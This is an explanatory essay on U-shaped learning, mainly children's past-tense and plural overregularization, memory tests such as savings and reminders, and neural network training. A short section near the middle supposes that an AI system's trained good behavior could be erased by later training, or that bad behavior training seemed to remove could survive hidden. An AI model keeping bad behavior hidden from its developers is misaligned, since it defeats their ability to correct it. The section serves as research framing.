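# U-shaped learning in children and neural networks as a precedent for lost and recovered behavior

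## What is U-shaped learning, and why does it matter for AI?

In U-shaped learning, correct behavior appears, gets worse, and then returns. The standard example comes from children learning English. A young child says "went", later says "goed" at least some of the time, and finally returns to "went" for good. A graph of the child's correct past tenses against age falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a U. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many other kinds of learning, and the University of Delaware describes it as a challenge to theories that learning simply accumulates.

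A child who says "goed" instead of "went" probably didn't copy it from a parent. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, points out that parents almost never make such errors. English has about 180 irregular verbs, and all the others take -ed. The child has noticed the regular pattern and applied it to an exception, which linguists call overregularization. Children make this error in only a small share of the cases where they could, but it is a sign of progress because it shows that they have learned a general way to form past tenses.

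It is much less clear what happens to "went" while the child says "goed". Lancaster University's glossary entry *U-shaped learning* defines the pattern as "the unlearning of previously learned knowledge and its subsequent re-learning", which implies that the child lost the correct form. Marcus holds instead that "went" stays in the child's memory, but that the child sometimes fails to retrieve it and adds -ed to "go" instead. Both accounts predict that the child will say "went", then "goed", then "went" again, so a definition should describe this behavior without assuming a cause.

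### What a learner does and what a learner has stored

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, whether or not it is showing at the moment. The stock example in philosophy is a fragile glass, which has the disposition to shatter when something strikes it even if nothing ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two cases in which behavior is a poor guide to disposition. Pack the glass in protective material and it will survive a blow, though most people would still call it fragile; philosophers say that the packing "masks" the disposition. The opposite case is a styrofoam dish that stands near someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish that makes it. Strike the dish and it ends up in pieces, yet it was never fragile. The hater "mimics" a disposition that the dish does not have.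 (Some philosophers resist the usual verdict on the glass. They say that the packed glass has only a disposition to break when struck *without* packing. The dispute is a reminder to state the conditions under which one expects a behavior.)

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between learning and performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, give the example of someone who rides the bus to work in a new city and gradually learns the route, but doesn't show it until the day they have to drive. In Tolman and Honzik's classic 1930 experiment, three groups of rats ran a maze daily for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, and one never did. The third found none until day 11, and until then made as many errors as the group that never got food. Once food appeared, the third group's errors dropped at once to about the level of the group that had always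 had it, which showed that these rats had been learning the maze all along.

A reorganization is a change in the structure that produces behavior. For example, a child who starts to build past tenses from a general pattern has probably reorganized something, while learning one more verb is only a small adjustment. The idea is also common in research on second languages. Georgia Tech's *U-Shaped Course of Development* cites the linguist Rod Ellis, who attributes temporary drops in proficiency to learners reorganizing what they know to make room for new knowledge.

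### Kept, hidden, erased or relearned

When a learning system reorganizes, one of four things can happen to an older disposition. It is *kept* if the learner goes on expressing it throughout, as when a cyclist learns to drive and still rides as well as before. It is *hidden* if it remains in storage but does not show, as when a man cannot think of a former neighbor's name but recalls it at once on hearing the first syllable. It is *erased* if it is gone. Ten years after a short trip, for example, no hint brings back a traveler's hotel room number, and learning it again would take as long as learning any other number. It is *relearned* if it is gone and the learner then builds it again from new experience, as when a cook completely forgets a recipe, reads it again and makes the same dish.

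In any case of U-shaped learning, recovered behavior alone does not show whether the disposition was hidden or relearned, because both lead to the same correct performance. Children, for example, hear adults say "went" throughout the period in which they say "goed", so they could relearn it, and their return to "went" is no evidence that they knew it all along. To distinguish the two, an investigator has to test the learner during the dip or control what the learner experiences between the loss and the recovery.

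Real cases may also fall between pure hiding and pure relearning. A learner can lose part of what it stored and rebuild it around what remains.

### Tests that tell the fates apart

If a learner passes every test of ordinary performance throughout the reorganization, the disposition has been kept. If the learner fails a direct test, meaning a plain request for the behavior, the disposition may be hidden or erased. Three other kinds of test help show which: a reminder, a savings test, and stimulation or inspection of the stored trace.

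| Test during the dip | If hidden | If erased |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test: ask for the behavior | Fails | Fails |
| Reminder: give a cue that does not teach the answer | Behavior can return | Behavior does not return |
| Savings test: teach it again and measure the effort | Faster than learning something new | No faster than learning something new |
| Stimulation or inspection: activate the stored trace, or look for it | Behavior returns, or the trace turns up | Neither |

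When a reminder brings back a lost behavior, it is good evidence that the memory survived only if the reminder could not have taught the behavior by itself. Yang, Zattera and colleagues met this condition with fruit flies in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila* (2026). They exposed flies to an odor together with electric shocks for one minute, which made the flies avoid the odor. A day later, the flies no longer avoided it. The researchers then put them back in the training chamber with the odor but no shocks for two or three one-minute sessions, and the avoidance returned. Control flies that had gone through the procedure without shocks did not avoid the odor after the same reminders. Since the reminders could not teach a fly that the odor was dangerous, the shocked flies must have retained that information.

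The same experiments show why a failed reminder is weak evidence that a memory has been erased. When Yang and colleagues changed the lighting or removed the chamber's electric grid during the reminder, the memory did not return, even though it still existed. Misleading reminders could also produce false memories, so a recovered memory may differ from what the animal first learned.

Evidence from children is rarely this clear. UC Irvine's *Words & Rules* (2008), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a conversation in which a child says "readed" twice, then objects when the father says it too: "Will you stop that, Papa?" The child evidently knew that the past tense was "read", but the father had supplied the answer by using "read" correctly a moment earlier. The exchange therefore suggests but doesn't quite prove that the child had the correct form in memory while making the error.

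#### Savings

Savings is the term for people relearning something they once knew faster than they learn something new. Psychologists take this as a sign that the original learning left a trace. Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885), in *Memory*, introduced the idea with a poem that someone has learned by heart and, half a year later, cannot recall at all. Relearning the poem takes less time than learning it did originally, and less time than learning a similar poem of the same length. The second comparison is needed because people get better at memorizing with practice, which would make them quicker with both poems.

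Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write the quantity as

$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

where $L$ is the time needed to learn the material at first and $L_t$ is the time needed to relearn it to the same standard after a delay $t$. If the first learning took 1,000 seconds and relearning takes 800, savings is 0.2. It is 0 if relearning takes as long as the first time and 1 if the learner needs no relearning.

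They also show why this measures what is left of the memory. Suppose that study adds strength to a memory at a steady rate $\nu$, so that the required strength is $\nu L$, and that after the delay only a fraction $f(t)$ of it remains. Relearning has to make up the difference:

$$\nu L = \nu L\, f(t) + \nu L_t$$

Dividing by $\nu L$ and rearranging gives $Q(t) = f(t)$, so savings equals the surviving fraction, however long the original learning took. This result assumes that strength grows steadily with study, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well but may not hold for every learner.

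Ebbinghaus tested himself on lists of nonsense syllables. Relearning a list saved him about half the original work after an hour, about a third after a day, and about a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours on it, and got similar results.

Savings, the faster relearning of something forgotten, shows that some of the original memory survived, but not how much. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* (Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares two explanations in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Either the memory trace has decayed and the learner rebuilds it from the remnants, or the trace is intact and relearning restores access to it. Painful shocks to one side of the body make the slug withdraw its siphon for longer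 when something touches that side. In most animals the effect fades within a week, but a mild reminder shock, too weak to produce a lasting memory in an untrained slug, brings it back. If the slugs were rebuilding the memory, their nerve cells should show the changes in gene activity that accompany new learning. The changes after the reminder bore almost no resemblance to those after new learning, with a correlation of 0.04. This simple memory therefore looks more like one that was intact but inaccessible, though many other memories may work differently.

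#### Looking for the trace itself

The most direct approach is to intervene in the brain. An engram is the set of brain cells, and the changes in them, that store a particular memory. The review *Engram neurons* distinguishes memories that are unavailable because the engram has degraded from memories that are only inaccessible. It reports many experiments in which researchers activated engram cells in rodents and recovered memories that had seemed lost. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, mice remembered an object after a day but remembered it poorly after two weeks. Stimulating the engram cells helped the mice recall the object, and inhibiting the cells prevented recall, which is good evidence that those cells carried the memory.

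Researchers still disagree about what such results show about how memories are stored. The usual explanation is that normal retrieval requires strengthened connections between engram cells. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* disputes this, pointing out that a drug that blocks the making of new proteins and causes amnesia when given after training can restore the memory if the animal gets it again just before the test.

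Stimulation can also mimic a memory. Yang and colleagues found the silent trace in their flies as a weakened response to the odor in one pair of neurons, which normally don't affect whether a fly approaches or avoids a smell. When they shut off the same neurons in untrained flies during exposure to an odor, those flies later avoided it too, despite never having been shocked. An experimenter who saw only the avoidance would wrongly conclude that these flies had a memory of the shock. Untrained controls are therefore as important for this test as for the others.

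### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program gives the network an input, compares the output with the desired one, and computes the error as a single number. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called gradient descent, changes each weight $w$ to $w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update many times.

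A neural network stores many lessons in the same weights, so training on one thing can change its response to another. In Marcus's example, training on "glow" and "glowed" strengthens the connections from the sound "ow" to the sound "owed". "Grow" uses some of the same connections, so the network becomes more likely to produce "growed", even if it previously produced "grew".

Each step is a small adjustment, but over many steps the network's internal method can change. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) describes how networks with more weights than training examples can first memorize the examples and then, with further training, shift to a more general rule. Something like the child's dip can occur during training. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), networks that learned a dominant pattern with known exceptions could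 partly acquire the exceptions, slide back toward the pattern, and then recover.

Networks have one great advantage over children for researchers, who can save checkpoints, or copies of all the weights at one moment of training. They can run any of the tests above on copies from before, during and after a dip, and can know exactly which examples the network trained on in between.

### The question for AI

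Developers train AI systems to behave well, for instance to answer honestly or to refuse to help with a crime, and then often train them further for other purposes. If a network later reorganizes, its good behavior could be kept, hidden, erased or relearned. Which of these happens affects what developers should do, because hidden behavior might come back with a small amount of training, while erased behavior will return only if later training teaches it again. A child who says "goed" hears "went" every day, but a network sees examples of the good behavior only if its developers provide them. The same question applies to bad behavior that training seems to have removed, where the worry is that it is only hidden.

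## How deep is the dip in children's past-tense verbs?

In 1963 the psycholinguists Susan Ervin and Wick Miller reported that children use a few irregular past tenses correctly before they start to overregularize, and Courtney Cazden reported the same in 1968. As Marcus, Ullman and colleagues point out in *Overregularization* (1990), all three researchers found the wrong forms alongside the correct ones. Textbooks nevertheless turned their remarks into a stage in which "goed" replaces "went" altogether. The idea of a stage still appears in teaching materials. PPLI's *Worksheet 6.2* (2022), an Irish classroom handout, has pupils predict what a child in the "overregularisation stage" might say instead of "swam", "caught" or "put".

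The size of the dip matters because it bears on whether the child loses "went" or only sometimes fails to retrieve it.

### Early counts and how to measure errors

Kuczaj (1977), in *The Acquisition of Regular and Irregular Past Tense Forms*, supplied some of the first detailed figures. He recorded 14 children between two and a half and five and a half for an hour a week over six weeks, and followed his son Abe for almost three years. The 14 children's overregularization rates ranged from 1.1% to 38.9% of the occasions that called for an irregular past tense. Abe's rate was 2.4% at two and a half, 45.5% at three, 15.5% at three and a half, 40.9% at four, 4.2% at four and a half and 20.3% at five, so his errors did not follow a smooth U. Even at three, he got more than half of these verbs right. Kuczaj also heard "went", "goed" and "wented" from children at the same point in development, and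 concluded that children lose the errors gradually, verb by verb.

Percentages like these depend on what goes into the total. Young children often leave the tense off, as in "Yesterday I come", and Kuczaj's totals include such bare verbs. Most later work leaves them out and uses the overregularization rate:

$$R = \frac{E}{E + C}$$

Here $E$ is the number of overregularized forms, including both "goed" and "wented", and $C$ is the number of correct irregular past tenses. The rate measures how often a child overregularizes an irregular verb when the child marks the past tense at all.

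This choice makes children's early performance look better. At two and a half, Abe produced the correct past tense only 57.1% of the time when one was needed, mostly because he used so many bare verbs. His overregularization rate at that age works out to about 4%. The U therefore starts high because young children rarely produce a wrong past-tense form, even though they often leave the verb unmarked.

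### 11,521 past tenses

Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and four colleagues made the largest count in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992). They searched transcripts of 83 children's everyday speech and found 11,521 irregular past tenses. The median overregularization rate was 2.5%. The rate stayed low and roughly constant from age two into the school years, though children made the errors with most irregular verbs.

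The 1990 version of the study, which covers 69 of the children, gives figures for each child. Of the 25 children with individual transcripts, six made no errors, in samples of 52 to 130 past tenses. Only three had error rates above 8%: Naomi (9%), April (13%), and Kuczaj's son Abe (23%, or 24% in the final version). Abe produced 511 of the 804 errors in the whole collection. This makes him the best source of errors to study but also an unusual child, and much of the later argument is about how far to trust his record.

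A low average over several years could still hide a short, deep dip. Marcus and colleagues give the example of a child who makes no errors for 28 months and errs 96% of the time in one further month, for an average of only 3.3%. So they looked at single months. The error rate in the worst month was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and 50% for Abe. Because they picked these months for being the worst, chance probably makes the figures somewhat too high. None of the four children had a month with more wrong forms than correct ones.

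Children's error rate falls slowly over several years. Marcus puts it at 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first graders and 1% for fourth graders. Adults still make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities, though this rough estimate depends on guesses about how often adults make slips of any kind.

#### Was there really a correct period first?

If a child errs only once in forty times, a small early sample may contain no errors by luck. To test this, Marcus and colleagues calculated how likely each child's opening run of correct forms would be if the error rate had never changed. With a constant error rate $p$, the chance of $n$ correct forms in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Sarah's rate was 3.1%, and she produced 253 correct forms before her first error, so the chance is $0.969^{253}$, or about 0.0004. Adam's run was 424, with a chance of 0.0006. Both probabilities are low enough to conclude that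 these two children did get worse.

For three other children, there is too little evidence to decide. Eve made her first error after eight correct forms, about when her overall error rate would predict, and the runs for Naomi and Allison were short enough to be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that each form is independent of the last, but children often repeat themselves. If Sarah's forms had all come in identical pairs, the probability of her run arising by chance would rise to about 0.02, which is still low.

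The children also made these errors on verbs they had already used correctly. This was true of 15 of the 23 verbs Adam overregularized, 15 of Sarah's 26, and three of Eve's nine.

#### Plurals and experiments

Marcus found a similar pattern in nouns. *Children's overregularization of English plurals* (1995) reports errors such as "foots" and "mans" in the speech of ten children. Their mean overregularization rate was 8.5%, which did not differ significantly from their rate for past tenses. The plurals also followed a U-shaped course.

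Experiments have produced much higher rates of overregularization than everyday speech. In one that Kuczaj published in 1978, five- and six-year-olds overregularized 49% of the time when he asked them for past tenses. Marcus and colleagues suspected that the method raised the rate, because the experimenter says the plain verb just before the child answers, as in here is a girl who knows how to *swing*, and yesterday she did the same thing. They tested this on 91 occasions when Abe used both the right and the wrong form of a verb in a single recording. An adult had said the plain verb before 10.4% of his errors and 4.4% of his correct forms. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it is consistent with their suspicion.

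Kuczaj also asked children to judge puppets' sentences, and the youngest accepted up to 89% of the overregularized verbs. This doesn't necessarily mean they didn't know the correct forms, because a child may politely accept almost anything a puppet says. Comparing how often they accepted each form is a better test, and the children favored the correct form in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### What an average can hide

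Suppose a child says "went" correctly 90 times and uses rare irregular verbs 10 times, getting 5 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate for the rare verbs alone is 50%. If the ten rare uses come from five verbs, each right once and wrong once, the child makes errors on five of the six irregular verbs in the sample. Averaging the six verbs' error rates, with each verb counting equally, gives about 42%.

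All three figures are correct. The 5% is how often a listener hears a mistake, and the other two describe how well the child handles particular verbs. To find out whether children ever temporarily get worse at a verb, researchers need the rates for individual verbs, which are hard to get because rare verbs seldom appear in recordings.

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, found this problem in the data behind the low rates. Abe, for instance, said "said" 277 times and got the verb wrong only three times. That one verb counts almost twice as much in his overall rate as all the verbs that appear fewer than ten times combined.

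Adam's case is more surprising, because his overall rate was so low. As Maslen, Theakston and colleagues report in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (2004), Maratsos calculated an overall rate of 3.6% for Adam but 54% for the verbs that appear one to nine times in his transcripts. These were 22 of his 53 irregular verbs. (Marcus and colleagues put Adam's overall rate at 1.8%. They counted forms of "be", "do" and "have", and verbs such as "put" that don't change in the past, most of which Maratsos left out as doubtful cases. The choice of verbs alone can therefore double a child's rate.)

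Marcus and colleagues excluded verbs with fewer than ten uses when they compared verbs, because a single error can swing such a verb's error rate from 0% to 100%. Maratsos replies that an average over 22 verbs is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. That is true, but the average still rests on only 132 uses at most, because none of these verbs appears more than six times.

Adam may also not have learned the correct forms of these verbs yet, in which case his errors would not show that he had lost them. Maratsos therefore looked only at what Adam said after his first correct use of each verb, and the error rate was still high. Sarah's error rate was also high by this measure, although she made errors on rare verbs less often than Adam did.

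#### How little of a child's speech is on tape

Maratsos also argues that the recordings sample only a small part of Adam's speech. They average about 45 minutes a week. If a child talks for about 40 hours a week, the tapes hold about one-fiftieth of what Adam said, and if a verb appears on them ten times, he probably used it about 500 times.

Suppose a child uses the past tense of "see" 50 times a week and needs 100 uses to stop saying "seed". The period of errors lasts two weeks, and the tapes will contain about two examples from it, followed by years of correct ones. For a verb the child uses only once a week, the same 100 uses take almost two years, but the tapes will still contain only about two examples from that period. Frequent verbs would look nearly perfect whether or not the child went through such a period, so their low error rates can't rule one out.

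Abe's fuller record lets one watch some of these periods. Maratsos sorted the 15 irregular verbs with the richest data:

- Eight, including "eat", "go", "make" and "think", reached a rate of zero, but only after weeks or months in which Abe used both the right and the wrong form.
- Three ("come", "win" and "hear") showed no clear improvement by the time recording stopped at age five.
- Three ("say", "find" and "forget") gave him almost no trouble at any point.
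- "Fall" was wrong until he first said "fell", and then almost always right.

Averaging errors over a long period can hide a dip. Abe made mistakes with the past tense of "see" fairly often in the first five months after he began to use "saw", but his error rate for the verb over the whole period was only 3%. His error rate was much higher for "come", with 54 errors and 19 correct uses.

Marcus and colleagues had called most of the same curves chaotic, which is partly justified because many monthly points are based on fewer than five uses. But their own statistical test shows that the differences between verbs are too large to be chance, and the verbs Abe used less often had higher error rates on average, as they would if practice matters. Abe doesn't seem to have had trouble finding words, since his grammar developed early and he did well on a vocabulary test. He was unusual in how early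 he mastered the regular ending relative to the irregular forms.

### A denser record

Maslen and colleagues dealt with the sampling problem by recording one English boy, whom they call Brian, far more often. They taped him at home with his mother for about five hours a week from his second birthday until he was three years and three months old, then for about five hours in one week of each month until he was almost four. The 330 hours of recordings contain about 8–10% of what he said, compared with 1–2% in the older studies.

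Brian produced 1,263 correct irregular past tenses and 107 wrong ones, an error rate of 7.8%. The rate rises to 9.6% if each verb is counted only until he had clearly mastered it. This would give him the third-highest error rate among the 25 children in the earlier study, about level with April and far below Abe. He made no errors on 28 of his 52 irregular verbs.

He made his first error at two years and five months, and errors came and went for the next five months. From two years and ten months they were almost continuous. His error rate peaked a month later at 43.5%, in one batch of seven recordings, and was below 20% in most later batches. The peak may be partly due to chance because it comes from a single batch, but it is about seventeen times the median of 2.5%.

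The rates also varied with how often Brian used a verb:

| Brian's uses of the verb on tape | Number of verbs | Mother's uses, average per verb | Average overregularization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 29 | 52 | 23.1% |
| 10–49 | 16 | 157 | 13.8% |
| 50–99 | 3 | 736 | 14.3% |
| 100 or more | 4 | 961 | 1.9% |

The error rate for the rarest verbs is the least reliable. "Drink", "know" and "sweep" each count as 100% wrong because Brian used each of them only once in the past tense on the tapes, and got it wrong. The middle rows are more informative. The recordings captured at most a tenth of the family's talk, so Brian had probably heard the correct past tense of each of these verbs more than a thousand times, and he still got them wrong about one time in seven.

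"Go" is the only verb in Brian's speech whose past tense clearly got worse and then recovered within the two years. He first said "went" at two years and three months, and the tapes have 21 correct uses before the first error, at two years and ten months. Over the following two months or so he got it wrong 11 times and right 35 times, an error rate of 24%. In the worst batch he was wrong three times out of four. After that the errors stopped. His error rate for "go" over the whole two years is only 5.4%, so even for this verb the overall figure hides most of the dip.

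Brian's errors on "come" lasted much longer. He used "came" correctly 18 times before his first error, which was in the same batch of recordings as his first error on "go". From then until the recordings ended, he got it wrong roughly a third of the time, and his last error was almost a year after his first. He made errors on "fall" over a period of 13 months, and his overall error rate for that verb was 18%. "Eat", "throw", "fly" and "drive" also showed no clear recovery before he turned four.

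Brian's plurals are evidence against Marcus's finding that nouns and verbs behave alike. The overall error rate was similar, at 5.6%, but the errors began three months earlier than those with verbs. He overregularized nouns more than verbs at first, and verbs more than nouns later. Less frequent recording would probably have missed the difference. Brian is only one child, though, so his recordings show what can happen in a normal childhood but are little evidence of how common it is.

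### One dip or many?

Two patterns could produce a U-shaped graph. A child's whole past-tense system might get worse and later recover, with most verbs affected at the same time. Or each verb might dip at its own time, and the graph would show the sum of those dips.

The evidence suggests that the verbs start to go wrong at around the same time but recover separately. Adam and Sarah produced hundreds of correct forms of various verbs before making any error, which would be very unlikely if each verb began its dip independently. Brian's first errors on "go", "come" and "drive" all appeared in one batch of recordings, just as errors became continuous across his speech. The timing of recovery varied much more. Brian needed about two months for "went" and at least a year for "fell", and Abe had settled "ate" but not "came" by the age of five. Adam said "feeled" at almost three and was still saying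 it at five.

Neither side's preferred figure is therefore a good measure of how much correct behavior a child loses. The median error rate of 2.5% describes children's speech fairly well, but it depends heavily on a few very common verbs that children seldom get wrong. The 54% error rate for Adam's rare verbs comes from a small sample of the verbs he found hardest. Brian's record suggests that when a common verb does dip, the child gets a quarter to a third of its past tenses wrong for two months to a year. Other common verbs, such as "say" and "find", hardly dip. Children probably make more errors on less common verbs and take longer to master them, sometimes well into the school years. Abe's record shows that an otherwise ordinary child can have a much deeper dip than most.

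The wrong forms did not generally replace the correct ones in any of these children. Abe could say "comed" and "came" within two sentences of each other. Children keep using the correct forms of common verbs throughout the dip, so those forms have not been erased. It is harder to tell whether the correct forms of rare verbs were lost. Eight of the 23 verbs that Adam overregularized do not appear in their correct form on any earlier tape. He may have known those forms but not used them while he was being recorded, or he may never have learned them, in which case his errors with those verbs were not a loss.

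## Why do children start saying "goed", and why do they stop?

Children keep using "went" during the dip, so the regular pattern has not erased it. An explanation has to account for why a child who can produce "went" sometimes says "goed" instead, and why the child later stops.

Parents' corrections probably don't explain why children stop saying "goed". When Abe told his father that he had "writed" on some paper, his father answered "Oh that's right" and carried on. In another conversation that Marcus and colleagues reproduce, a child said that a teacher "holded" the baby rabbits. The adult used "held" in two questions, but the child said "holded" twice more.

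In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) looked for such moments in a large archive of recorded speech. Children up to age four made 197 errors with irregular plurals, such as "mouses". Adults responded with the correct form 50 times and repeated the child's error 32 times. After the 50 corrections, the children immediately fixed the error twice and repeated it five times. They may have learned something that showed only later, but in two experiments, three- and four-year-olds learned at least as well from hearing the correct form beforehand as from hearing it after a mistake.

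### When memory fails

Marcus explains the errors with a memory for irregular forms and a rule that adds -ed to any verb. To say that someone went home, a child first searches memory for the past tense of "go". If the search turns up "went", this blocks the rule, and the child says "went". If the search fails, the child applies the rule and says "goed". (Marcus and colleagues suggest that "wented" comes from a partial failure, in which the child finds "went" but not the information that it is already a past tense.)

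Adults do the same with verbs they hardly know. The old verb "shend", meaning to shame, has the past tense "shent", but almost anyone asked for it would say "shended". Someone who heard "shent" once might well say "shended" again if asked two years later. Many ordinary verbs are still this unfamiliar to a three-year-old. Adults also overregularize when hurried. In one experiment, they did so between 6% and 31% of the time under time pressure, depending on the type of verb.

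On this account, the errors start because the child learns the rule. A child who can't recall "went" and doesn't yet have the rule leaves the verb bare, as in "Yesterday I go". A child who has the rule says "goed" instead. The timing fits this account, since children add the past-tense ending to regular verbs more often once the errors begin. Before his first overregularization, Adam put the ending on only 8% of the regular verbs that needed it, compared with 73% during the period of errors. The figure rose from 11% to 66% for Eve and from 44% to 85% for Sarah. The dip therefore doesn't require the child's memory for "went" to get worse, only a change in what the child says when that memory fails.

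On this account, children who say "goed" still know "went" but momentarily fail to recall it. The errors fade as hearing and using "went" make it easier to recall.

### Two acceptable forms

Maratsos objects that this account predicts the wrong timing. If a known irregular form blocks the rule and retrieval seldom fails, errors should become rare soon after the child learns the form. Of the 15 verbs with the most data for Abe, only "fall" clearly followed this pattern. Abe used "ate" in the first month of recordings but kept making errors with "eat" for many months.

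Maratsos proposes that "went" and "goed" compete. Once children can add -ed freely, they retain "went" but also treat "goed" as an acceptable past tense, much as adults accept both "dove" and "dived". Because they keep hearing "went" and never hear "goed", they gradually stop using "goed".

The two accounts differ over what the child lacks during the dip. If retrieval is the problem, the child knows that "goed" is wrong but can't always recall "went", and practice in recalling it should be enough to end the error. If the forms compete, the child does not yet know that "goed" is wrong and has to learn this from what other people say.

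The sounds of Abe's errors offer some support for competition. The psycholinguist Joseph Stemberger found that Abe tended to choose whichever form had the vowel he used more often. He said "comed" persistently but "finded" rarely, because the vowel of "found" was the more common one. It is less obvious why the sound of the regular form should matter if Abe used that form only when he couldn't find the irregular one. But a common vowel might also make an irregular form easier to retrieve. Marcus reports that children were no more likely to overregularize verbs that resemble many regular ones, as "feel" resembles "heal" and "peel". This points against competition, since one might expect those regular verbs to strengthen a form like "feeled".

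Maratsos concedes that one could save the retrieval account by assuming that children need hundreds of uses before they can reliably retrieve a new irregular form. The retrieval account would then predict the same behavior as the competition account. But it would also imply that Abe, probably the best word learner of the three children Maratsos studied, had by far the most trouble retrieving words.

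### Improvement without feedback

A dip can also occur while the memory for the correct form grows steadily stronger. Ramscar and Yarlett (2007), in *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, show this with a model of plurals, which children learn more slowly than past tenses. Each plural has a strength $a$ between 0 and 1, which measures how firmly the child connects the word with its meaning. Each encounter with the word raises the strength by

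$$\Delta a = \eta\,(1-a)\,(1+sR)$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, $R$ is the summed strength of the other plurals formed in the same way, and $s$ sets how much those plurals help. Ramscar and Yarlett set $s$ to 0.3 and gave the model 50 regular nouns and one irregular noun. The regular plurals help one another, so for a given remaining gap they can gain strength almost 16 times as fast as "mice", which gets no help.

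When a child sees several mice, the word "mice" competes with the habit of ending plurals in -s. With a single irregular noun, the model's equations reduce to a comparison between $a$, the strength of "mice", and $(1-a)\,r$, where $r$ is the average strength of the regular plurals. If "mice" has reached 0.2 and the regular plurals 0.6, then $(1-a)\,r$ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is more than 0.2, so the model favors "mouses". Later, when "mice" has reached 0.6 and the regular plurals are at their maximum of 1, $(1-a)\,r$ is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so the model favors "mice".

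The strength of "mice" never falls in this model. The dip occurs because the regular plurals at first become stronger than "mice", then level off while "mice" catches up. "Mice" can therefore return without anything suppressing the regular form.

Seeing mice and trying to name them should strengthen a child's memory of "mice", even if the child says "mouses", but it should also strengthen the regular plurals. This account therefore predicts that practice without correction will help children whose errors are already declining, but will make children whose errors are still increasing worse.

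Ramscar and Yarlett first tried this with ten five- and six-year-olds, who named pictures for a puppet in four sessions over nine days. The experimenter praised them whatever they said. The children improved, but they could have heard the correct plurals at home between sessions, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 children of about the same age in a single 20-minute laboratory session. These children went through the pictures four times, and nobody told them the correct plurals. Among those included in the analysis, the average number of correct answers on the six irregular nouns rose from 2.5 in the first two rounds to 2.8 in the last two.

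The gain is small and statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The difference between stronger and weaker children is better evidence. Those who did well at first improved from 3.57 correct answers to 4.03, while those who did badly fell from 0.56 to 0.38 and made more overregularization errors. The two groups moved further apart, whereas chance alone would tend to bring them closer together.

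In a further experiment, the children only had to say whether they had seen the pictured things before, not name them, between the first and last tests. Six-year-olds again improved and four-year-olds got worse. Children who did the same task with colors showed no significant change, but the comparison with this group was not quite significant. The decline among younger children may help explain why *Of mouses and mans* (Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky, 2022), an earlier paper on three- and four-year-olds, concluded that children's errors lead to more errors.

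A child cannot learn the word "mice" from a picture of mice, so the older children's improvement is evidence that they had the correct plurals in memory while they were making the errors.

Ramscar and Yarlett also tested this more directly with 12 children, averaging about four years old. The children produced the correct irregular plural only 20% of the time, but when they heard the correct plurals, they picked the right picture 81% of the time. When one puppet said "mice" and another said "mouses", they chose the correct puppet 66% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time, about chance, for words they had overregularized themselves. These children seem to have known many of the correct plurals without knowing that the regularized ones were wrong, which fits competition better than blocking.

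### How "went" could count against "goed"

If children have to learn that "goed" is wrong, and nobody tells them, they must infer it from what they hear. Linguists have proposed two ways they might do this. In preemption, the child hears "went" where "goed" would have fitted, and takes this as evidence that people don't say "goed". In entrenchment, "goed" seems less acceptable the more often the child hears any other form of the verb, including "go" and "going", without ever hearing "goed".

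Preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate in children, because every sentence that counts toward preemption also counts toward entrenchment. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, separated them by controlling what language models learned from. They studied a childhood error different from "goed", saying "Mom laughed the baby" for "Mom made the baby laugh". The correct sentence preempts the error, while a sentence like "The baby laughed" counts only toward entrenchment.

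They trained small language models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they made two versions of the text. One lacked all the sentences of the "made the baby laugh" type with that verb, and the other lacked an equal number of the verb's other uses. They then measured how unlikely each model found sentences such as "Tommy laughed Mary". (They had removed all verb endings from the text, so the models actually saw "Tommy laugh Mary".)

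Contrary to what preemption predicts, for most of the verbs, models that had never seen the correct alternative, such as "made the baby laugh", gave a lower probability to the error, "laughed the baby". The result is probably due to the many verbs that allow both patterns, as in "boiled the water" and "made the water boil". The models apparently learned that the two patterns go together, so seeing a verb in one pattern made the other more likely.

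When Wang and colleagues removed the "made the baby laugh" pattern for every verb at once, they did find a weak effect in the direction of preemption. Their results don't show that entrenchment works either, since both versions of the text contained each verb equally often.

We can learn little from the study about whether "went" preempts "goed". Without verb endings, the models could not learn the difference between "go" and "went". "Went" and "goed" also compete much more closely than two ways of building a sentence do, because they mean exactly the same thing. The results do show that a learner can hear the correct form many times without treating it as evidence against the wrong one.

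### The child who objects to "readed"

The child who says "readed" and then protests when the father copies it is a useful test for all these accounts. Failed retrieval explains the protest most easily, because recognizing a word is easier than recalling it. The child can fail to recall "read" while speaking and still notice that the father's "readed" is wrong.

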